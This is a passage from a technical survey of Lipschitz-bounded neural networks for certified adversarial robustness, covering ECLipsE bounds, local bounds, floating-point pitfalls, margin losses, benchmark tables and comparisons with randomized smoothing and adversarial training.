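These are the Schur complements of the LipSDP matrix, up to scaling. Any positive diagonal $\Lambda_k$ that keeps every $M_{k+1}$ positive definite proves the Lipschitz bound

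$$\gamma=\big\|W_LM_L^{-1}W_L^\top\big\|^{1/2}.$$

ECLipsE chooses each multiplier $\Lambda_k$ with a small semidefinite program that involves only $W_k$, $W_{k+1}$ and the matrix $M_k$ from the previous step. The total time therefore grows linearly with depth. The bound can be looser than LipSDP's because ECLipsE fixes each multiplier without using the weights after $W_{k+1}$.

A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no semidefinite program. It uses

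$$\Lambda_k=\frac{c}{\|W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top\|}\,I$$

with $c=1$. Syed and Hu showed that any $c$ between 0 and 2 gives a valid bound, and that 1 is not always the best choice. For the two-neuron network that computes $|x|$, the formula gives $\gamma=\sqrt{2/c}$. This is 1.41 for $c=1$ and approaches the exact value, 1, as $c$ approaches 2. With output weights $(1,-1)$, the network computes $x$ and the bound becomes $2/\sqrt{c(2-c)}$, which is smallest at $c=1$. The two networks have the same input weights, so the best $c$ depends on the next layer, which ECLipsE-Fast ignores when it chooses $\Lambda_k$.

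Syed and Hu also derived other closed-form multipliers. One replaces the spectral norm with sums of absolute values along the rows of $W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top$, the same technique AOL uses to rescale its weights. Another subtracts a diagonal matrix before taking the norm. Each takes little computation, so Syed and Hu recommend trying them all with several values of $c$ and keeping the smallest bound.

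On three-layer MNIST networks with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, the best formula lowered the ECLipsE-Fast bound by 3% to 8%, for example from 18.8 to 17.3. On random networks with 100 neurons per layer, the improvement grew from about 3% with 20 layers to 9% with 100 layers, where the bound fell from 74.6 to 67.6. The row-sum formula was best on every random network but worst on three of the four MNIST networks.

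Xu and Sivaranjani compared these approaches on random networks with 30 to 70 layers and 60 to 120 neurons per layer. LipSDP exceeded their one-hour limit unless they split the network into pieces of ten layers. GLipSDP failed on 60-layer networks with more than 60 neurons per layer. ECLipsE gave bounds close to those of LipSDP-Neuron applied to the pieces. ECLipsE-Fast finished almost instantly, and its bounds were tighter than those of LipSDP-Layer applied to the pieces.

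### Bounds that hold near one input

All these bounds apply to every pair of inputs, but a certificate for one image needs a bound only near that image. For example, when the input to the two-neuron network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$ is between 2 and 4, one neuron is always active and the other never is, so their slopes are exactly 1 and 0. With these slopes, the matrix inequality proves a bound of 1 on this interval, while LipSDP's global bound is 2.

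ECLipsE-Gen-Local narrows the range of possible activation slopes as it moves through the network. Suppose the inputs lie within a distance $\delta$ of an image. For each neuron, the square root of its diagonal entry in $W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top$ bounds how fast the value entering the neuron can change as the network's input changes. Multiplying this bound by $\delta$ limits how far that value can move from its value at the image. The resulting range determines which slopes the activation function can have, and the narrower slope interval enters the matrix inequality for the next multiplier.

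If the local bound is $L_\delta$ and the image has margin $m$, the certified radius is

$$r=\min\left(\delta,\ \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L_\delta}\right).$$

The minimum is necessary because $L_\delta$ applies only to inputs within distance $\delta$. A small $\delta$ usually gives a small $L_\delta$ but also limits the radius, so it helps to try several values of $\delta$.

Local bounds can be much smaller than global ones. For a 30-layer network with 128 neurons per layer, the product bound was $3\times10^{10}$, while the gradient at the chosen input had length 0.0015. As $\delta$ shrank from 5 to 1/3,125, the local bound fell nearly to the length of the gradient, the lowest value a valid bound could have there. For a 40-layer network and $\delta=1$, the local bound was less than one ten-millionth of the global bound from LipSDP applied to ten-layer pieces.

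Xu and Sivaranjani also tested the method on an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons and at least 98% accuracy. They had trained it with a penalty on the derivatives of its outputs. They computed local bounds around 20 images for eight values of $\delta$ from 1/2 to 1/256. The product bound was 236, and the local bounds gave a mean certified radius 6.14 times as large as it did. The comparison does not show how much of this gain comes from restricting the inputs, because a global semidefinite program would also have improved on the product bound.

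Local bounds lose the main computational advantage of a global bound, because the semidefinite program has to run again for every image and every $\delta$. Certifying the 10,000 MNIST test images at eight values of $\delta$ takes 80,000 runs, while a network with a built-in bound needs 10,000 forward passes.

Some of the paper's printed slope formulas are also wrong. For tanh on values between $-1$ and 1, the formula gives a maximum slope of 0.42, but tanh has slope 1 at zero. For ELU, the activation used in the MNIST test, the printed minimum slope for negative values is a constant, but the true slope approaches zero. The paper's general definition, which takes the smallest and largest slope over the whole range, is correct. If the code follows the printed special cases, its local bounds and the 6.14-fold gain are not guaranteed.

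### Certificates in floating-point arithmetic

The proofs behind these certificates assume exact real numbers and exact spectral norms. A program rounds its numbers and often stops iterative calculations before they converge, so it can report a radius that the proofs do not support.

Power iteration, which CPL and LiResNet use, approaches the spectral norm from below. For a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, starting with equal parts of both singular directions, the estimate after five steps is 0.990. An error of 1% hardly matters for one layer, but if 50 layers had the same error, the product of the estimates would be 41% too low and the certified radius 68% too large.

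Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration as a remedy, because it approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose:

$$G_1=W,\qquad G_{i+1}=G_i^\top G_i,\qquad \|W\|\le\|G_i\|_F^{1/2^{\,i-1}}.$$

Each step squares the singular values, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is never smaller than the largest singular value. In the same example, the bound starts at 1.345 and falls to 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001. Stopping early makes the certified radius smaller than necessary but keeps it valid, apart from rounding errors.

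Programming errors can be more serious. While writing a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the code, Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo, an earlier method for training and certifying networks with a global Lipschitz bound. According to Brau and colleagues, in one demonstration GloRo certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but an even larger share had adversarial examples within that distance, so nearly all of these certificates were false.

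Semidefinite programs raise a different numerical problem. At the smallest valid $\gamma$, the LipSDP matrix has an eigenvalue of zero, which a small solver error can make negative. For the two-neuron network that computes $|x|$, the exact solution is $\Lambda=I$ and $\gamma=1$. If the solver returns $\Lambda=1.000001\,I$ with $\gamma=1$, the matrix is no longer positive semidefinite and the proof fails, but raising $\gamma$ to 1.000001 makes the proof valid again. A reliable implementation therefore checks the returned matrix and increases $\gamma$ by more than the possible rounding error.

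ECLipsE-Gen-Local includes such a check at every layer. If the solver's multiplier fails the check, the program switches to a simpler variant and, if necessary, to a closed-form multiplier. Xu and Sivaranjani also limit the size of the multipliers, because when a neuron's minimum and maximum slopes coincide, its multiplier can grow without changing the optimum, and mixing very large values with small ones makes the calculation unstable.

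Rounding remains a problem when the bound is built in. LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic to reduce the compute needed to keep its matrices orthogonal, and Brau and colleagues warn that its Lipschitz bound then depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. The bfloat16 format stores only two to three significant decimal digits. Each of LipNeXt's 32 blocks multiplies by an orthogonal matrix three times. If rounding let each multiplication stretch a vector by one part in a thousand, the network's bound would rise from 1 to about 1.10.

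Computing an upper bound on each matrix's norm in higher precision after training would correct the radius for this effect. The scores also contain rounding errors, which can make the margin look larger than it is. A rigorous certifier has to subtract a bound on these errors from the margin before calculating the radius.

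## Clean accuracy against certified accuracy

A sound Lipschitz bound makes a certificate valid, but the certified radius also depends on the margin. The loss function determines how strongly training favours large margins over a few more correct predictions.

### Choosing γ amounts to choosing a temperature

If a network has Lipschitz bound $\gamma$, dividing its scores $F$ by $\gamma$ changes neither its predictions nor its certified radii, because the margin and the bound are divided by the same factor. The value of $\gamma$ therefore matters only during training, where the loss depends on the absolute size of the scores.

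Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, which turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. A temperature $t>0$ divides the scores first:

$$\ell_t(F,y)=-\log\frac{e^{F_y/t}}{\sum_je^{F_j/t}}.$$

Training $F$ at temperature 1 gives the same loss as training $F/\gamma$ at temperature $1/\gamma$. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) conclude that tuning the temperature is equivalent to tuning the Lipschitz bound. Their temperature multiplies the scores, so a high value there corresponds to a small $t$ here.

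Suppose a two-class network with Lipschitz bound 1 classifies an image correctly with a margin of 0.5. At $t=1$ the correct class has a probability of 62%, so training can still reduce the loss a good deal by enlarging the margin. At $t=1/16$ the probability is already 99.97%, so training concentrates on images that the network classifies wrongly or correctly by only a small margin.

The function $|x|$ shows how this affects accuracy. Suppose the sign of a 1-Lipschitz score $f(x)$ decides between two equally common classes, so $|f(x)|$ is the certified radius. All negative examples lie at $x=0$. Of the positive examples, 90% lie at $x=1$ and 10% at $x=-0.2$. At any temperature $t$, a function of the form $f(x)=|x|-a$ minimizes the loss, and only $a$ depends on $t$.

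At $t=1$ the best value is $a\approx0.46$. The classifier gets the small group wrong, so its clean accuracy is 95%, but every correct prediction has a radius of at least 0.46. At $t=0.05$ the best value is $a\approx0.17$. All predictions are then correct, but only the examples at $x=1$, 45% of the total, have a radius above 0.17. The lower temperature raises clean accuracy from 95% to 100% but cuts certified accuracy at radius 0.4 from 95% to 45%.

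As $t$ grows further, minimizing the loss approaches maximizing the average margin, where wrong predictions have negative margins. Béthune and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier can misclassify almost half of all examples even if the classes do not overlap.

In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of residual network on CIFAR-10 with different Lipschitz bounds. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack at a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

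| Bound during training | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

As the Lipschitz bound increases from 4, clean accuracy rises and certified accuracy falls. A bound of 1 gives worse results than 4 in every column, so too high a temperature lowers accuracy without improving robustness.

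Rescaling a network's scores after training cannot replace choosing the bound used in training, because that bound changes which function the network learns, while rescaling only changes its stated confidence. Chiron and colleagues looked for networks whose stated confidence matches their actual accuracy. For a network trained with bound 1, multiplying the scores by about 1.85 gave the best match, but training from the start required a bound of about 32. In object detection, where a network must also locate the objects, *LipSSD* (2026) controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness with the same parameter.

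### Losses that ask for a margin

A margin offset $m$ makes the requirement explicit by subtracting $m$ from the correct class's score during training. Brau and colleagues give the resulting loss as

$$\ell(F,y)=-t\,\log\frac{e^{(F_y-m)/t}}{e^{(F_y-m)/t}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{F_j/t}}.$$

Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced the offset, and Prach and Lampert added the temperature in their AOL paper. A typical offset for a target radius $\varepsilon$ is $m=\sqrt2L\varepsilon$, the margin the certificate requires.

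With two classes and a margin of $M$, the loss is $t\log(1+e^{(m-M)/t})$. As $t$ approaches zero, it becomes $\max(0,m-M)$, which stops decreasing once the margin reaches the target $m$. A larger $t$ smooths this corner, so increasing the margin beyond $m$ still reduces the loss. Brau and colleagues note that larger temperatures $t$ improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy.

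The Lipschitz bound rescales both settings. Since

$$\frac{\gamma F_y-m}{t}=\frac{F_y-m/\gamma}{t/\gamma},$$

a network with bound $\gamma$ trains like one with bound 1, offset $m/\gamma$ and temperature $t/\gamma$. When Wang and Manchester raised $\gamma$ in their experiments, they lowered the target radius and the temperature together.

Chiron and colleagues varied the offset while automatically adjusting the Lipschitz bound after each epoch to keep the network's confidence accurate. Raising the offset from 0 to 3 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 76.9% and raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 34.5% to 63.1%. Another table in the paper lists certified accuracy without an offset as only about 26%, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

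GloRo turns certification into a classification problem. It adds an artificial class, here called $\bot$, whose score is

$$F_\bot(x)=\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)+\sqrt2L\varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is the class with the highest ordinary score. If $F_\bot$ is lower than $F_y$, the margin exceeds $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$ and the prediction has a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. For example, take scores of 1.0 and 0.6 with $L=1$. At $\varepsilon=0.25$ the artificial class scores 0.95 and the certificate holds. At $\varepsilon=0.36$ it scores 1.11 and wins, so the network cannot certify the image. GloRo applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the artificial one, and the optimizer learns to keep $\bot$ from winning.

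EMMA, the loss used to train LiResNet and LipNeXt, replaces the single offset with one per class. The offsets depend on which class is the runner-up for the current image, so the network is trained to have a large radius against that class instead of against all classes equally. For LipNeXt's ImageNet networks, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius.

Under ordinary cross-entropy, images whose margins are already comfortably above the target keep contributing to the gradient. BRONet's logit-annealing loss reduces their contribution, which leaves more of the network's capacity for images it cannot yet certify. On ImageNet, this change of loss helped LiResNet more than switching to BRO layers did.

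### Published results for the main designs

The LipNeXt paper by Hu and colleagues compares most of the designs on three datasets. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at 36/255 and at 108/255, in percent. None of these networks used generated images.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 74.6 / 61.4 / 32.1 | 43.3 / 29.2 / 11.0 | not listed |
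| SOC | 76.3 / 62.6 / 36.0 | 47.8 / 34.8 / 15.8 | not listed |
| LOT | 77.1 / 64.3 / 36.3 | 48.8 / 35.2 / 16.2 | not listed |
| CPL | 78.5 / 64.4 / 33.0 | 47.8 / 33.4 / 12.6 | not listed |
| AOL | 71.6 / 64.0 / 49.0 | 43.7 / 33.7 / 20.7 | not listed |
| SLL | 73.3 / 64.8 / 47.1 | 47.8 / 36.7 / 22.2 | 32.1 / 23.2 / 12.0 |
| Sandwich | not listed | 46.3 / 35.3 / 20.3 | 33.4 / 24.7 / 13.4 |
| LiResNet | 81.0 / 69.8 / 42.9 | 53.0 / 40.2 / 19.2 | 40.9 / 26.2 / 8.9 |
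| BRONet | 81.6 / 70.6 / 42.5 | 54.3 / 40.2 / 20.3 | 41.2 / 29.0 / 12.1 |
| LipNeXt, 64M parameters | 81.5 / 71.2 / 45.9 | 53.3 / 41.3 / 21.8 | 42.5 / 32.0 / 15.2 |
| LipNeXt, 256M parameters | 85.0 / 73.2 / 43.3 | 57.4 / 44.1 / 22.2 | 45.5 / 35.0 / 18.0 |

The SLL row uses corrected figures for the two CIFAR datasets, but its Tiny-ImageNet figures still come from the faulty code.

On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt is 13.4 percentage points ahead of AOL in clean accuracy, but 5.7 points behind in certified accuracy at 108/255. AOL certifies 68% of its correct predictions at that radius, and LipNeXt certifies 51%. At the same radius, SLL also has higher certified accuracy than both LipNeXt networks on CIFAR-10 and ties with the larger one on CIFAR-100, although Hu and colleagues name AOL as the only network that beats LipNeXt in any of these comparisons.

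On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raises clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 2.0 points, but lowers certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the larger network is better at every radius.

### How much the layer type matters

The networks in this table differ in depth, loss function and training time as well as in their layers. Hu and colleagues also reprint a more controlled test from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. That test put seven methods in the same overall architecture and trained them with images from a diffusion model. In the next table, "measured norms" means LiResNet's penalty-based method, and the last two rows are LipNeXt's own results with generated images.

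| Method | Parameters | CIFAR-10: clean / 36/255 / 108/255 | CIFAR-100: clean / 36/255 / 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 59M | 85.7 / 76.4 / 52.2 | 59.4 / 47.6 / 26.3 |
| Cholesky | 68M | 85.4 / 76.6 / 53.3 | 59.4 / 47.4 / 26.9 |
| SLL | 83M | 85.6 / 76.8 / 53.3 | 59.4 / 47.6 / 27.0 |
| Cayley | 68M | 86.7 / 77.7 / 54.3 | 61.1 / 48.7 / 27.5 |
| Measured norms | 83M | 86.7 / 78.1 / 54.2 | 61.1 / 48.9 / 27.6 |
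| SOC | 83M | 86.6 / 78.2 / 54.1 | 60.9 / 48.9 / 27.8 |
| BRO | 68M | 87.2 / 78.3 / 54.5 | 61.6 / 49.1 / 27.2 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 88.2 / 79.2 / 54.9 | 62.1 / 51.2 / 27.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512M | 92.7 / 81.7 / 55.8 | 63.6 / 55.2 / 28.3 |

At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the seven methods are within 1.9 points of each other. The penalty-based method, which has no built-in bound, is only 0.2 points behind the best. Cayley and BRO layers were 9.2 points apart at this radius in their original networks, but are 0.6 points apart here. Most of the earlier gap therefore came from differences in the rest of the network, the loss and the training data.

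The choice of layer still matters despite this result. The gaps were wider in the 2024 comparison under equal time limits, and layers that need a lot of memory restrict a network's depth. So a layer's speed and memory use may matter more than the set of matrices it can represent.

This test did not include sandwich layers. Their advantage over orthogonal layers in Wang and Manchester's experiments was larger than 1.9 points, but those networks used ReLU and were trained without generated images. It is unknown whether the advantage would hold in a stronger architecture.

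### Underfitting, overfitting and the amount of data

Researchers long suspected that Lipschitz networks are too constrained to fit their training images. Prach and Lampert wrote in their 2023 paper on N-activations that fitting the training data generally seemed harder than generalizing. Hu and colleagues say that such models often underfit even CIFAR-100.

A year later, Prach and Lampert (2024) presented evidence against this explanation in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They trained a convolutional CPL network and a fully connected AOL network on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, with an offset of $\sqrt2$ and without the usual random changes to the images. Both networks fitted the training set with large margins. The AOL network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at radius 1, but both networks did much worse on test images. The networks had enough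 capacity to fit the 50,000 training images but generalized poorly. With far more data, capacity could become the limit again.

Hu and colleagues saw a similar problem, called robust overfitting, when they enlarged LipNeXt on the small datasets. Clean accuracy kept improving but certified accuracy fell.

To measure the effect of dataset size, Prach and Lampert trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They used proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets, so every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the dataset raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. Longer training on a fixed dataset helped much less, and the gains levelled off. MNIST and CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern, except that the curve was flat near chance level and near 100%.

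They suggest a simple reason for the constant gain per doubling. If a prediction depends on the few training images closest to the test image, the chance that the $n$th training image is among them is proportional to $1/n$, and the sum of these chances grows with $\log n$.

Small datasets can hurt certified accuracy more than clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert proved this by constructing an artificial task for any training set size $n$. Each input has $d-1$ coordinates that are randomly $1$ or $-1$, with $d=\lceil\log_2n\rceil+7$. An unknown rule assigns one of two labels to each combination of these coordinates. One more coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number $\delta$.

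A linear classifier that reads the tiny coordinate is always right, but a perturbation of size $\delta$ can erase the signal. A robust classifier has to apply the rule that determines the label from the other coordinates. There are 65,536 combinations of these coordinates, and 1,024 training examples cover at most 1.6% of them. Because the rule can be any function, the training labels give no information about the remaining combinations, and a robust classifier does no better than chance on them on average. A perfectly robust classifier exists for each rule, but no learning method exceeds 51% robust accuracy averaged over all rules.

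Photographs share some of this structure. Prach and Lampert split the CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 of the 3,072 components leaves 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still classified 85% of these reduced test images correctly, but a CPL network's certified accuracy was 9%. With only the first 16 components, which hold 72% of the variance, the ordinary network's accuracy was 43% and the CPL network's certified accuracy was 31%. Much of the information that helps ordinary networks generalize therefore lies in variations too small for a certified classifier to use.

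In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) enlarged the training set for certified networks with images from diffusion models, which learn to produce new pictures resembling a dataset. According to Brau and colleagues, certified accuracy rose steadily with the number of generated images.

Generated images raised the clean accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt network on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 88.2%, and its certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. The last figure exceeds the 49.0% that AOL reached at that radius without generated images. The 512-million-parameter LipNeXt network did better still at every radius, so a larger network helps again when there are enough images.

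The gain per doubling seems to shrink, however. If it stayed at 5 points, adding a million images to the original 50,000 would raise certified accuracy from about 62% to 84%. Prach and Lampert cite 78.1% as the best result for a 1-Lipschitz network trained with this much generated data. They found that their own networks also gained less and less unless the networks were made larger, and they suspect that the lower quality of the generated images is part of the reason.

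When Chiron and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 training set from 50,000 to 10,000 images, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 25.8% to 37.6%. This does not contradict the findings above, because their method chooses the Lipschitz bound automatically, and the bound fell from 35 to 16. The smaller bound made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images, where accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.4%.

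### Whether the trade-off is inherent

In the example with $f(x)=|x|-a$, the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. The groups at $x=0$ and $x=-0.2$ belong to different classes and are 0.2 apart, so no classifier can classify both correctly with a radius above 0.1. More generally, perfect accuracy with a certified radius of $\varepsilon$ everywhere is impossible if two inputs of different classes are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

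Accuracy and robustness do not seem to conflict on the usual image datasets. Béthune and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are separable. Prach and Lampert point out that people classify such images accurately and are not misled by tiny perturbations, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. Neither argument shows how large the robustness radius could be for every possible photograph.

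The Lipschitz condition itself also does not rule out an accurate classifier. For two separated classes, the signed distance from an input to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is a 1-Lipschitz function. Its sign gives the correct class and its size is the exact distance to the nearest misclassified point, so its certificates are as large as possible. Béthune and colleagues also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels, which shows how complicated its decision boundaries can be.

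Prach and Lampert tested whether the architecture prevents good generalization. They trained one 1-Lipschitz network design with the loss

$$\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\left(\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{s}{\mathrm{std}(s)+t}-e_y\right),\,y\right),$$

where $s$ is the vector of scores, $\mathrm{std}(s)$ is its standard deviation and $e_y$ has a 1 at the correct class. At $t=0$, multiplying all scores by the same number leaves the loss unchanged, so training has no reason to produce large margins. The network then reached 93.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to an ordinary network, and 0.0% certified accuracy at 36/255. At $t=0.1$ it reached 76.8% and 61.7%. The same design can therefore do well on either measure, but no value of $t$ that they tried gave good results on both.

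Loose bounds explain part of the loss in certified accuracy. In the experiment by Chiron and colleagues, the network with a bound of 128 classified 32.8% of images correctly under AutoAttack at radius 0.5, but its certified accuracy at the much smaller radius of 36/255 was 0.8%. Unless AutoAttack missed most harmful perturbations, the network is far more robust than its certificate indicates. With a bound of 1, the two figures were 47.5% and 55.9%, which leaves much less room for a loose certificate. Networks trained for clean accuracy apparently have looser bounds, so certified accuracy exaggerates how much robustness they lose.

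At these small radii, the evidence that limited data causes the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy is stronger than the evidence that the two inherently conflict. Training with generated images improved both, which would not have been possible if the networks had already reached the limit set by an inherent conflict. For a fixed dataset and architecture, the choice of loss still trades one kind of accuracy against the other.

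### Randomized smoothing and adversarial training

Randomized smoothing also relies on a Lipschitz bound, but obtains it by adding noise. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that a base classifier chooses the two most likely classes when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the image. The certified radius is

$$r=\frac\sigma2\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Brau and colleagues explain that the function $\Psi^{-1}(p_A)$ has Lipschitz bound $1/\sigma$ whatever the base classifier is. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.32. The method can only estimate these probabilities from its noisy copies of the image, which is why its certificates are not certain.

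*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches at equal Euclidean radii on classifying every pixel of a street scene. It measures the share of pixels guaranteed to keep their correct class.

For the Lipschitz network, the certificate for a whole image limits how many pixels a single perturbation can change. If pixel $i$ alone has a certified radius of $R_i$, changing the classes of a set of pixels takes a perturbation of length at least $\sqrt{\sum_iR_i^2}$, where the sum is over that set. If every pixel had a radius of 0.05, for example, a perturbation of length 0.1 could change at most four. When the radii differ, adding up their squares from the smallest until the total reaches the square of the perturbation's length gives the largest number of pixels that the perturbation could change.

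| Method | Forward passes | Time per image | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 1 | 0.1 s | 81.8% | 77.3% |
| Smoothing | 60 | about 60 s | 53.5% | 38.9% |
| Smoothing | 80 | 62 s | 83.1% | not reported |
| Smoothing | 120 | 63 s | not reported | 84.8% |

On street scenes, smoothing gave better guarantees with enough passes, but took about 600 times as long. When Massena and colleagues applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network on photographs of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to do better at radius 0.1. Its advantage on street scenes therefore probably came from a more accurate base network, which had no Lipschitz constraint. They acknowledge that it is hard to match the best smoothing methods with Lipschitz networks when computing time is plentiful.

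Adversarial training attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. It gives no certificate, so the two approaches can be compared only by accuracy under attack. Chiron and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 with networks based on ResNet-18, using AutoAttack at a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

| Training | Clean | Under attack at 0.5 | Certified at 36/255 |
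|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 0.3% | none |
| Adversarial | 87.0% | 61.9% | none |
| Lipschitz, offset 0 | 86.6% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| Lipschitz, offset 3 | 76.9% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

At almost the same clean accuracy, the adversarially trained network was 18.6 points more accurate under attack than the Lipschitz network. Lowering clean accuracy by another ten points reduced the gap to 8.9 points. But a stronger attack could lower the 61.9%, whereas the last network is at least 63.1% accurate under any attack of length 36/255.

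Larger Lipschitz networks might do better under attack, but Hu and colleagues report only certified accuracy for LipNeXt. The 74% robust accuracy often quoted for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is not comparable either, because it is for perturbations measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.
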